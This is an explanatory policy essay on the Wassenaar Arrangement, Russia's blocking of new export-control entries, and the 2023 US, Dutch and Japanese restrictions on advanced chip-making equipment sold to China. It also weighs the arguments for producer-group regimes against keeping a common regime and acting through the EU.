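# The Wassenaar Arrangement and the US–Dutch–Japanese controls on chip-making equipment

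## How Wassenaar works, what Russia blocked, and the 2023 three-country deal

An export control is a legal rule that requires companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Many of these rules cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The same machine tool, for example, can shape car parts or missile parts. If only one government restricts these goods, a foreign competitor may make the sale instead, so Western governments have coordinated their lists of controlled goods since the early Cold War.

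The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is the main body through which countries coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, including the United States, most of Europe, Japan, India, Ukraine and Russia. China is not a member. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed outside the Arrangement to restrict sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China. Governments and analysts have argued ever since over whether small groups of producing countries should take over work that a broad body does by consensus, and how hard Washington may push its allies.

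### From proposal to licence

A Wassenaar control starts as a proposal from one member government. National experts then work on the technical wording, which must specify the type of machine and the performance level above which the control applies. The plenary, which normally meets in Vienna around the start of December, adopts the result only if every member agrees. Members submitted 105 proposals in the 2022 round, according to Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes*, a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

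The resulting control lists bind members politically but not legally, and each government has to write them into its own law, which can take most of a year. The European Union did not bring the 2024 changes into force until 15 November 2025, through the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025).

Exporters must apply for a licence to sell a listed item abroad, but the listing does not ban the sale. The Arrangement's founding documents make the licensing decision "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", so one member can allow the sale of a listed machine to a buyer that another member has just refused. That phrase is important in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

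Wassenaar's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), ran from 1950 to 1994 and never had more than 17 members, according to *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a report for the US Congress. It targeted the Soviet Union and its allies, along with China, and never published its control lists. Members drew up those lists by consensus, as Wassenaar's members do. But a CoCom member that wanted to sell a highly controlled item to a proscribed country also needed the unanimous consent of the others, so each could veto another's exports. Its partners noticed that the United States asked for the most exceptions and cast the most vetoes.

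Unlike CoCom, the Wassenaar Arrangement is officially not directed against any state or group of states. Its founding text gives its purpose as preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms and related technology. The founders also dropped the CoCom veto that let a single member stop a shipment. A Wassenaar member can block only new entries on the control list, a power Russia has had from the beginning.

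### The record since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both countries and most of Ukraine's arms suppliers were members of Wassenaar, where any member can block a decision. Russia has not blocked every update to the control list since then, although some accounts describe the list as frozen. The law firm Hogan Lovells, for instance, wrote in *EU updates dual-use control list* that Russia has used its veto since 2022 "to block updates".

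At the plenary that ended on 1 December 2022, members added entries for certain electric motors for submarines and for supersonic flight technology. They also revised the entries on high-performance computers, some lasers and equipment for jamming satellite navigation. Proposals on quantum technologies, 3D printing and the jamming of drones stayed open. Brockmann expected those to need more time "irrespective of the geopolitical situation".

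The first reported veto came in 2023, when Russia blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies, according to *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann and Héau's SIPRI chapter for that year. The chapter qualifies the claim with "reportedly" and cites a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the US official in charge of export controls, so the account comes from one side. The 2023 plenary still added controls on equipment used to produce certain electronic components, with Russia's consent. This shows that members could still agree on some controls on production equipment, although the chair's description is too general to show how similar these machines are to the ones at the centre of the later dispute. Other Wassenaar decisions entered EU law through the European Commission's *2024 update EU control list dual use items* (2024), including new parameters for signal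 analysers and an entry on noise-reduction equipment for vessels.

The best public evidence for 2024 comes from the European Commission (2025), in the memorandum to its next list update. The Commission wrote that the changes adopted by the export control regimes that year were "restricted in number", and it blamed Russia's behaviour. This remark covers several regimes together, so it is a loose measure of Wassenaar alone.

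By 2025 Russia was blocking more additions. SIPRI's summary of the year, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, reports that a Russian veto kept several items off the Wassenaar list, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted controls on those items themselves. Members still updated existing entries. The chair of the plenary of 3–4 December 2025, the Japanese ambassador Kaifu Atsushi, reported revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also deleted entries on some temperature sensors and on underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer consider militarily significant. The chair's statement mentions no new entries, although its list is not exhaustive. The next plenary, due in December 2026, was to mark the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary.

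"Paralysis" is therefore too strong a word. Members kept fixing existing entries on the list throughout, and they clearly kept adding new ones until the end of 2023. But they were increasingly unable to add the emerging technologies that Western governments cared about most, and the fixes do little to address concerns about quantum computers or advanced chips.

Some of that failure has nothing to do with Russia. Members had been discussing several of the emerging technologies for years before the first reported veto. Control lists set performance thresholds, which in a fast-moving field can be out of date by the time 42 governments agree on them. The US Senate Banking Committee had already called the Arrangement "the least effective" of the multilateral regimes in 2001, as Casey notes, partly because it lacked a rule against undercutting another member's refusal. Expelling Russia would remove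 one obstacle to new entries but would not fix these other problems.

### Washington moves first

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued broad rules on sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, which took effect in stages over the following two weeks. The rules target the ability to make logic chips, which do the computing, of the 16-nanometre generation or finer; DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, of 18 nanometres or finer; and NAND, its long-term memory, of 128 layers or more.

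The Department used two kinds of control, and the difference between them matters in every later argument about gaps. The first covers 11 types of equipment used only to make advanced chips. Sellers need a licence to ship these to anyone in China. The Department presumes it will refuse licences for Chinese-owned buyers, but it reviews applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies from trusted countries. The second control covers a much wider range of equipment that can make both old and new chips, and it requires a licence only if the receiving factory produces chips beyond the thresholds. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. Its 14-nanometre plants lost access to both types of equipment, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy the general-purpose type.

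The US government gave national security as its reason and openly named China. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, linked the technologies to weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles, autonomous systems and mass surveillance. The rules deal at length with the supercomputers that China uses to develop nuclear weapons and missiles.

The administration consulted allies beforehand but acted alone, and CSIS gives two reasons. Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were already buying equipment as fast as they could, so the administration wanted to act quickly. It also wanted to show allies that it would not ask them to bear costs that the United States would not bear itself. The Wassenaar route probably looked unattractive too, since Russia was a member and had invaded Ukraine eight months earlier.

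The United States took a gamble by imposing the controls alone. No foreign company made a substitute for the 11 listed types of equipment, so the United States could hurt China's chip industry on its own for a while. But Dutch and Japanese firms had closely related skills, and the rules had just removed their American competitors from a large and growing market. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but might need only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. If China got that help, the United States would have given up revenue and strengthened its own companies' rivals while barely slowing China.

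American companies did not dominate lithography, the step in chip-making in which machines called scanners use light to project a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer. In 2019 Dutch and Japanese companies held more than 99 percent of the world market for these machines. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The previous generation, immersion DUV scanners, project deep ultraviolet light through a film of water, and a factory can make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing the same wafer repeatedly. The Dutch government had stopped licensing EUV scanners for China in 2019, but China could still buy immersion machines.

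### The understanding of January 2023 and the national lists

In late January 2023 the three governments reached terms. They published nothing, and some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details were still open. The allies wanted secrecy, probably because they feared Chinese retaliation. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the Dutch and Japanese would not let their companies fill the gap left by American equipment makers, and that they would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines. CSIS inferred from the published evidence that the lithography restrictions started at immersion DUV, which the Dutch text later confirmed.

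Japan's controls took effect first, on 23 July 2023, after the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry amended its list in May to require export licences for 23 more items. Eleven are machines for depositing thin films on a wafer. Four concern lithography, three cleaning, three etching, one heat treatment and one inspection. The minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the controls were meant to prevent military use of the technology and were not aimed at any particular country. However, exporters can use a simplified general licence for 42 countries and regions, not including China.

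The Dutch government gave a longer explanation. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the trade minister, announced the controls on 8 March 2023 in a letter to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). The letter does not mention a three-country agreement, but refers to the government's own analysis and to talks with "international partners". It gives three aims for Dutch policy on chip technology: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted end uses such as military deployment, to avoid unwanted long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Only the first is about weapons, which gives some support to critics who suspect an economic motive behind the controls.

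When members of parliament asked how the measure compared with those of other chip-producing countries, the minister said in a reply published by the Tweede Kamer that it covered only Dutch technologies. In a second letter to the Tweede Kamer (2023), dated 21 April, Schreinemacher called the measures country-neutral, meaning that they specify items but not destinations. Legally, then, the "deal" is a set of separate national lists that each government defends on its own grounds.

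The Dutch order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. It relies on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state require export licences for unlisted goods for reasons of public security. CSIS had expected the Dutch to use a narrower article of EU law about weapons of mass destruction. "We've taken this step on national security grounds," Schreinemacher said in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The order's explanatory note adds that the chips in question can make a crucial contribution to advanced weapons and weapons of mass destruction.

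The order covers immersion scanners, three kinds of deposition equipment, the protective films for EUV masks (pellicles) and the machines that make those films, along with related software and technology. To reach the scanners, the ministry changed a constant in a formula. Wassenaar's list catches a scanner if its light has a wavelength below 193 nanometres, or if its "minimum resolvable feature size" (MRF) is 45 nanometres or less, where

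MRF = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and K is a fixed factor. An immersion scanner uses light of exactly 193 nanometres and has an aperture of 1.35. Wassenaar sets K at 0.35, which gives an MRF of about 50 nanometres, so the control does not cover the machine. The Dutch order sets K at 0.25, the physical limit for a single exposure, which lowers the MRF to about 36 nanometres, so the same machine needs a licence. Older "dry" scanners, with an aperture of at most about 0.93, still need no licence under the Dutch order because their MRF is roughly 52 nanometres.

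Under a second condition, the order covered a 193-nanometre scanner only if its overlay error was 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one already printed, and repeated exposure works only if successive patterns are aligned. This limit separated the newest immersion models from older ones. The ministry expected 24 licence applications initially and about 20 a year afterwards, which fits its claim to have chosen the controls with surgical precision.

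The Dutch government has since widened the list twice. An amendment of 6 September 2024, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), took effect the next day and added immersion scanners with an overlay error between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. The government's stated reason was that these scanners, too, can help make chips for advanced military uses. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the lithography market, identified them in its *Announcement* (2024) as its 1970i and 1980i models; the 2000i and later models already needed a Dutch licence. ASML would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences for the two older models. The United States had therefore required licences for these Dutch-built machines before the Netherlands did, which bears on how freely the Dutch government acted.

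The next extension went beyond lithography. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), published on 15 January and in force from 1 April, added more deposition equipment, cleaning tools, and instruments that measure overlay or find defects of 21 nanometres or less. It also covers software that optimises mask patterns for DUV lithography, and upgrades that raise a controlled scanner's output by 1 percent or more. The government's stated reason was again the risk of military use.

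In her March 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer, Schreinemacher promised to submit proposals to Wassenaar in addition to the national list, because multilateral controls work best. She saw little chance of consensus, since Russia could block the proposals. This was a forecast, not a report of a veto. At about the same time, CSIS went further and wrote that Russia had made clear it would veto any proposed reform of the list. The additions to the list in November 2023 do not support that claim.

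Whether the Netherlands submitted its proposal is hard to establish, since members keep such proposals confidential. Brockmann and Héau recorded only that it had said it would, and the explanatory notes to the later Dutch orders do not mention a Wassenaar vote. The one good piece of indirect evidence is the EU's 2025 update to its common control list. On 15 November 2025 the newest immersion scanners moved from the Dutch list to the EU list, while the 1970i and 1980i class stayed under national control (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2025). The update combined the regime decisions of 2024 with items that "could not be unanimously agreed" in the regimes, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. SIPRI describes the items that the EU took over after the Russian veto as ones that states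 had proposed and discussed within Wassenaar. If that description holds for the scanners, the Netherlands proposed controls on them and Russia blocked the proposal. This is the most likely reading, but it is still an inference, so the veto most often cited to justify bypassing Wassenaar on chip equipment is less well documented than the one on quantum technology.

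## The case for small groups of producers and a new regime

American politicians wanted a successor to CoCom long before Russia invaded Ukraine. A House committee called for "a new COCOM-like agreement" in 1999, according to Casey, but the idea faded in the 2000s as the US government focused on terrorism. Experts and officials began to revive it in about 2020. In February 2023 Estevez, the US export control chief, said he wanted "a fifth mechanism" alongside Wassenaar and the three regimes for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology.

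Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein made the argument most fully in *COCOM's daughter?*, a May 2022 article for the trade journal WorldECR. Wolf helped run export controls in the Obama administration and now advises companies on them as a lawyer. Weinstein was then a researcher at Georgetown University. They argue that there are limits to what one country can do alone, and that Wassenaar cannot organise the others.

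### Why act together, and why outside Wassenaar

Controls by a single country fail when someone else can supply the item. In CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* (2023), William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, repeats a colleague's comparison of unilateral controls to damming half a river. Wolf (2024) explained in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that a new US control on chip-making equipment almost always works at first because American firms are so strong in the field. But US rules apply to foreign-made goods only if those goods contain American technology or depend on it, so foreign toolmakers have a reason to replace their American parts and software. Once they have replaced them, the control no longer works and American firms have lost the sales.

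There is some evidence that foreign rivals pick up the sales American firms lose to unilateral controls. When China launched a chip programme called Project 909 in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German companies sold it sensitive equipment while US regulators were still discussing American firms' licence applications, according to CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* (2022). After the October 2022 rules, the American toolmaker Applied Materials cut its sales forecast for the quarter by about $400 million. A later CSIS report, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), described how toolmakers in third countries used the American controls to win Chinese customers. This is weaker evidence on how long a unilateral control delays China, which is the purpose of the policy. Wolf admitted that his view of the controls' effectiveness rested on "anecdotes and impressions", and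 said the Commerce Department lacked the resources to evaluate most controls properly.

The second premise is that few countries make the key tools. Reinsch notes that the few producers outside the United States are all American allies. *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the same point about Japan and the Netherlands. It contrasts chips with nuclear energy in the 1970s, when the United States was dominant enough to keep Taiwan and South Korea from developing their own nuclear facilities. Even a handful of producers may fail to act without an agreement, because, as CNAS (2026) observed, none wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market.

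Wolf and Weinstein think the producers cannot reach agreement inside Wassenaar because of Russia, which belongs to three of the four regimes and can block its own removal. Wolf's best evidence is the Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological items, which includes neither Russia nor China. It has recently added controls on novichok nerve agents, marine toxins and software for DNA synthesis. Wolf overstates his case by calling it the only regime to have made material changes in recent years, since Wassenaar members added entries in 2022 and 2023. The Australia Group also deals with weapons that almost every government has renounced, so its members have less to argue about. The *WorldECR* article also records that the first Trump administration persuaded the regimes to control 37 emerging technologies. Consensus with Russia was therefore workable before the war, though slow. Adding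 a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* (2024), by Altynay Junusova and Reinsch.

The last premise would hold even if Russia left. Wassenaar deals with arms and with goods that have military uses, and its founding text promises not to "impede bona fide civil transactions". Wolf and Weinstein list four problems that they think fall outside this mandate:

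- China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies
- the resilience of allied supply chains
- the use of commercial technology to abuse human rights
- "military-civil fusion", the Chinese and Russian policy of using civilian technology to strengthen the defence industry

Wolf calls the older controls "classical" because they cover items with a direct link to a weapon. The new "strategic" controls also cover items several steps removed from one. For example, the United States now restricts the equipment used to make chips for the computers that help design a missile.

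The Dutch and Japanese governments justified their 2023 controls on chip-making equipment by military use, which Wassenaar's mandate covers, so the mandate's limits matter less for this equipment than they seem to. The mandate is a barrier to broader measures, such as controls that name China or cover unlisted goods and repair services for particular Chinese factories. Wolf pointed out that neither Japan nor the Netherlands adopted such measures in 2023.

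### Working around Russia

The proposals that follow from this argument differ in how much new machinery they need.

| Design | Members | Scope | Who decides | Legal basis | Built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar minus one (informal) | Willing Wassenaar members | Items blocked by Russia or others | Experts agree informally, then each government acts | National laws | Yes, from 2024 |
| US licence exception | 11 countries at first | 24 technologies | Washington judges whose controls are equivalent | US regulation | Yes, September 2024 |
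| Mini-regimes | Main producers of one technology | One technology each | Consensus of the producers | National laws | Only for chip-making equipment |
| Wolf and Weinstein's regime | "Techno-democracies" | Blocked items, plus strategic and human rights aims | Members jointly; voting rule left open | A charter and new national powers | No |
| "CoCom 2.0" | US, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan | Chip-making equipment first | Left open | National laws, with a US act requiring diplomacy | No |

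"Wassenaar minus one" can mean expelling Russia or carrying on without it. Expulsion is close to hopeless because the Arrangement has no procedure for it and Reinsch expects other members to resist, leaving "Wassenaar minus three or four". Junusova and Reinsch found few precedents in other organisations. One was the South American trade bloc Mercosur's suspension of Venezuela in 2016.

Like-minded governments can work around a Wassenaar veto informally. National experts still discuss proposals in Wassenaar's technical group. If these governments conclude that a control would have passed without a veto from Russia or another member, each writes it into its own law. CNAS recommended using the group this way in 2023, as an interim measure, and Wolf dates the practice to spring 2024. That year, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway and others introduced national controls on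 emerging technologies. Together, their new lists cover quantum computers and their cooling systems, 3D printers for metal parts, scanning electron microscopes and additional chip-making equipment.

Wolf called this a victory and thought most allies would accept it more easily than a new organisation. But the national lists differ slightly, which creates extra work for companies that export from several countries. The method also does not solve the mandate problem, because the proposals originate in Wassenaar and are limited to its purposes.

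Japan's government similarly says it wants to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement", a phrase Junusova and Reinsch quote. In an interim review published on 24 April 2024, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry said the export control framework was "at a turning point". The ministry proposed stronger "catch-all" controls, which require a licence for unlisted goods when the buyer might use them for conventional weapons. It also proposed narrowing the range of goods covered and giving exporters clearer warning signs of risky deals. The ministry was also interested in working with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, none of which belongs to Wassenaar. Japan was therefore looking for partners well beyond the main producers, while keeping the Wassenaar list as the base.

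On 6 September 2024, the United States added an incentive for other countries to adopt matching controls. Its Commerce Department introduced new controls on emerging technologies and a licence exception that lets American companies export a controlled item without an individual licence if the destination country has an equivalent control on it. Eleven countries, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia, had adopted or announced such controls. The exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for each one. Wolf had made a similar proposal four months earlier, to require licences even for allies until they adopted the same controls.

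Junusova and Reinsch report that experts see this system as the future of export controls, since it needs no treaty and can grow one country at a time. They also give the main objection, which is that the system works only if governments know which companies in which countries matter, and outdated information could leave an important producer outside it. The system also has a political weakness, because no other government has a vote and Washington can change the terms by rewriting its own regulation.

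### One regime per technology

Reinsch prefers a set of "mini-regimes", each covering one technology and including only the countries that produce it. A small group of producers can reach consensus more easily than 42 governments, and no supplier is left outside to undercut it. He regards the 2023 understanding on chip-making equipment as essentially a mini-regime. *Optimizing U.S. Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, which he later wrote with Thibault Denamiel, makes mini-regimes one part of a larger plan and proposes a regime covering six fields, from quantum technology and semiconductors to uncrewed vehicles. The regime's members would control exports, agree rules on how the technologies are used, and coordinate their state investment to avoid duplicate subsidies, according to *New Export Control Regime Proposed for Critical Technologies*, a summary by the trade law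 firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Reinsch concedes the main objection, that other technologies may have many more producers than chip tools do. Even within the chip industry, Singapore, Israel and Taiwan have large design, packaging or manufacturing sectors, and none is a Wassenaar member. The 2022 CSIS paper proposes bringing them in, but each addition enlarges a group that is meant to be small. The problem is larger outside the leading economies. Junusova and Reinsch write that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls, while nearly 150 are in a "grey zone" of weak oversight.

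One possible reply is to keep mini-regimes for chokepoints and treat widely available goods differently. For those goods, Wolf and Weinstein recommend controls on particular buyers and uses. Such controls need legal powers that most allies lacked in 2022, apart from their new powers against Russia and Belarus. The success of the 2023 chip-equipment controls is therefore a poor guide to how small groups would work in a field such as biotechnology.

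### A permanent regime

Wolf and Weinstein want a standing body whose members would assess proposed controls. A control would fall within the regime's scope if it served an aim of the old regimes that Russia's membership now blocks, or if it addressed one of the four newer problems. The regime would not be a tool of trade protection, although they admit that the line between security and protectionism is hard to draw and list it among the open questions.

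To join, a country would need laws that let it control items outside the existing lists and target specific countries, including China and Russia. It would also need to fund its export control agency better and align its licensing and enforcement with those of the other members. In return, members would remove many restrictions on trade with one another, and most US controls on foreign-made goods would not apply to exports from their territory. The United States had already given that exemption to partners who joined its controls on Russia. Wolf and Weinstein advise starting small, with a joint statement of the Russia controls. The first new measure would probably be a shared licence requirement for unlisted goods going to military users in countries under arms embargoes.

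CNAS endorsed much of this in June 2023. It recommended a new regime with a core of "techno-democracies" to complement the existing ones, and suggested that members also coordinate investment screening. It also called for a high-level US envoy for export controls, a Commerce Department unit to study the controls' long-term economic effects, and a clear public statement of their security goals. *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, a CSIS report by Benson and Mouradian from November 2023, sets out the broadest plan. They weighed five options and found no clear best choice, but favoured an "Economic and Technology Security Regime" that would combine export controls and investment screening with work on supply chains and joint industrial strategy.

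Casey reports that some analysts think deals like the one of January 2023 already do what a new institution would. Wolf and Weinstein answer that informal cooperation fades unless governments write it into their laws and working routines, and that separate deals burden companies with conflicting rules. The mismatched national lists of 2024 suggest they were right about the conflicting rules.

Dissolving the Wassenaar Arrangement could also undermine national law, because many countries base their own controls on its lists. This is a good argument against replacing Wassenaar, but it has little force against Wolf and Weinstein, who want to keep the old regimes, or against Estevez, who also proposed an addition.

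China is the harder problem. European governments fear that a body aimed openly at Beijing would provoke it and endanger their trade. James Lewis, who has experience of Wassenaar's creation, says in CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime* (2022) that a regime has to start from a shared problem, and that preserving American technological dominance is not one. Wolf heard the same doubts at conferences in allied countries, where people asked him what 128-layer memory chips had to do with nuclear weapons. Another comment was "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." Some who understood the American reasoning quietly welcomed the unilateral controls because these helped local companies compete with American rivals. In CSIS's *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge* (2022), Reinsch draws a parallel with the Cold War, when some CoCom members supported controls on a technology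 only after they dominated the market for it.

Supporters reply that allies can be persuaded. Lewis would build the case on China's trade practices, theft of intellectual property and coercion of other countries. Wolf would involve allied militaries more and offer governments rewards such as access to US public procurement or a place in the G7, though he said most of his ideas for rewards were "probably bad ideas for other reasons". Lewis thought a determined administration could get an agreement before January 2025, but in 2026 supporters were still asking Congress to help start one.

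### The STRIDE Act and "CoCom 2.0"

Their bill is the STRIDE Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in November 2025. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, it would direct the Secretary of State to seek to align allied export controls across the semiconductor supply chain, from manufacturing equipment and design tools to technical assistance, and to report to Congress every quarter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44–0 on 22 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *STRIDE Act* page. It still needed to pass the full House and the Senate.

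Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* (2026) presents the bill as the path to a "CoCom 2.0". Its six members would start with chip-making equipment and later extend their controls along the supply chain, while Wassenaar continued alongside. The article overstates the bill's effect when it claims that it would "effectively establish a core coordinating mechanism". The bill would create a duty to negotiate and report, but the other five governments would still have to agree to a regime.

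Lewis doubts that any country would let Washington veto its exports again, as it could in CoCom. He recommends modeling a new regime on the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members share lists and norms but make their own licensing decisions. Such a regime would be easier to join, but members could approve exports that others had refused, as they can in Wassenaar.

*Just Security* proposes offering trade benefits to win over reluctant allies, and cites a US–Taiwan trade agreement that exchanges market access for closer alignment on export controls. For allies who still refuse, it supports the MATCH Act, a companion bill that would extend US controls to their companies. The Netherlands is one of the two indispensable partners in any toolmakers' group, and its cabinet opposes the bill as an infringement of Dutch sovereignty.

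## The case for keeping a common regime and acting through the EU

Producer groups are meant to stop sales that a consensus body cannot. In a June 2026 backgrounder for SIPRI, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, who both work there on arms and dual-use trade, worry instead about whether other countries will keep accepting export controls as legitimate.

### Legitimacy and imitation

Bromley and Maletta distinguish export controls from sanctions. Export controls have traditionally applied to all buyers and served aims that many states share, such as stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A sanction singles out a state or company to change its behaviour. The four regimes list goods rather than countries, and many governments outside the regimes use these lists as a reference for their own controls. India and Mexico once suspected the regimes of keeping advanced technology from them,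 but both later joined at least one.

This acceptance helps with enforcement, because controlled goods can pass through countries that belong to no regime, and officials there have more reason to enforce a general security standard than to help Washington against Beijing. Controls that target one rival or serve as bargaining chips weaken that reason. According to Bromley and Maletta, the United States under Joe Biden often went beyond the regimes' lists in its rules on China, but it kept to national security aims and supported the regimes' work. Under Donald Trump, they say, it has also used the controls to bargain in trade talks with China. If a government lifts a control in return for a trade concession, its allies will find it harder to believe that the item was too dangerous to sell.

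Bromley and Maletta also warn that other states will copy such methods. China already has, according to an April 2026 SIPRI backgrounder by Maletta and Fei Su. Since 2020 China has claimed that its export control laws bind foreign companies that re-export Chinese goods. Only the United States had made such a claim before, and China had strongly criticised that claim. China has also created lists of restricted foreign companies that resemble the American ones. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. In January 2026, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, it banned dual-use exports to military users in Japan.

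China has targeted Europe too. In July 2026 its Ministry of Commerce prohibited dual-use exports to 14 European entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. The ministry cited non-proliferation obligations, but its spokesperson also called the move a response to EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026).

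These cases show that China borrowed American tools, but not that it would have refrained from using such controls if the United States had. Bromley and Maletta admit there is no guarantee that China would stop now if others did. China's record also complicates their emphasis on neutrality. Maletta and Su note that most of China's controls on critical minerals are licence requirements that name no country, yet China has used them for coercion. Country-neutral wording is therefore not enough to make a control legitimate, and other governments must also be able to examine and share the reason for it.

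### How neutral are the Dutch and Japanese lists?

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese list of chip-making equipment names a target country. National lists in the EU apply to all destinations outside the bloc unless an entry provides otherwise, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). The Dutch rules on immersion scanners therefore applied to sales to Taiwan and South Korea as well as China.

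Licensing is less even, because exporters cannot use Japan's simplified licence for sales to China. But this is normal practice, and even a neutral Wassenaar list has never guaranteed buyers equal treatment. The EU also has general authorisations for low-risk destinations, and the Commission removed Russia from them in 2022.

The lists are neutral in wording, but the talks that produced them were about China, which makes it hard to call the lists themselves neutral. They followed American rules that openly named China, and Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* describes the Dutch restrictions on ASML as a response to US pressure.

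The controls on chip-making equipment still meet SIPRI's standard better than China's mineral controls do. The Dutch government published technical thresholds, gave a military reason for them and promised to take its proposals to Wassenaar, while some governments complain that China has not adequately explained its controls. The Dutch approach also allowed other European governments to adopt the same control-list entries without naming China as an adversary.

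### Russia's veto and China's application

The best reply to the legitimacy argument is that a veto held by a state at war is a poor source of legitimacy. Wassenaar exists to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms, and Russia has invaded Ukraine, another member. When Russia alone blocks a control, the other 41 governments may all have agreed that the item is dangerous. If so, the control has wider support than one that three countries agree in private, even though Wassenaar never adopted it.

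Bromley and Maletta call the veto arguably the most significant challenge facing the regimes. But they note that the regimes have kept working while proposals for alternative bodies have gained little traction, and they take this as a sign that the regimes do something no other body can. This argument is only partly convincing. No government has built the permanent regime that Wolf and Weinstein wanted, but fear of Chinese retaliation could explain that just as well as loyalty to Wassenaar. Governments have also adopted less formal alternatives, including the 2023 understanding and the matching national lists.

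China was criticising the regimes before the dispute over chips. The UN General Assembly adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions on the peaceful use of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. According to Maletta and Su, the resolutions object to "undue restrictions" on access to technology, particularly for developing states, and appeal to the rights that the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons give their members. Many countries in the Non-Aligned Movement have made the same complaint for decades. In 2022 China left open the possibility of alternatives to the regimes, but the 2024 resolution was milder and asked states only to consider guiding principles. China is a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the regime for nuclear exports, and a Chinese government white paper from late 2025 stresses its active role there.

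China also applied to join Wassenaar and the other two regimes in the 2000s. The applications stalled because members were still concerned about its proliferation record, and China then lost interest. Bromley and Maletta suggest reviewing the applications. They call this "highly challenging" at present, but hope that small steps towards membership would encourage China to drop controls that go beyond the agreed lists.

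The suggestion fits their view of legitimacy, but it would make Wassenaar less useful for controlling chip equipment. As a full member, China could veto any new entry on the machines that its chipmakers most want to buy. It would also see confidential proposals before they became law, and could stock up. A review without admission would avoid these problems, but it would give China less reason to change its controls.

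### The gap inside the single market

The EU had a more immediate reason to want common controls. Goods move freely between its members, so a control that only one of them adopts may be easy to avoid. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) calls this "forum shopping" and gives the example of a Spanish company that cannot export a product from Spain to a country outside the EU. The company can still sell the product to a customer in another member state that has no similar control, and that customer can then legally export it.

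The example is hypothetical, and the risk varies by product. Immersion scanners are very large, few companies buy them, and the maker has to install them, so diverting one through a neighbouring country would be hard to hide. Diversion is more plausible for components, materials and smaller instruments.

EU law already had a partial remedy. When a member state controls an unlisted item under Article 9 of the dual-use regulation, as the Netherlands did, it notifies the Commission, which publishes the item in a compilation of national lists. Article 10 then lets other member states require licences for the same item. Spain listed quantum and 3D-printing technology in May 2023, a month before the Dutch order, and the Commission published its first compilation that October.

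The white paper describes several faults in this system. A government does not have to consult anyone before it adopts a list, and it cannot find out whether other members have followed. Some members' laws do not let them copy another country's list publicly. Most members were applying the published controls, or planning to, through private notices to individual exporters, so a company without a notice might not know that it needed a licence. The Commission expected more national lists, and France, Italy and others added to what it called a "patchwork" when they adopted theirs in 2024.

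In January 2024 the European Commission proposed uniform EU controls on items that member states had supported controlling through the multilateral regimes, but where Russia or others had blocked agreement. Every member state would have to apply the controls from the same day.

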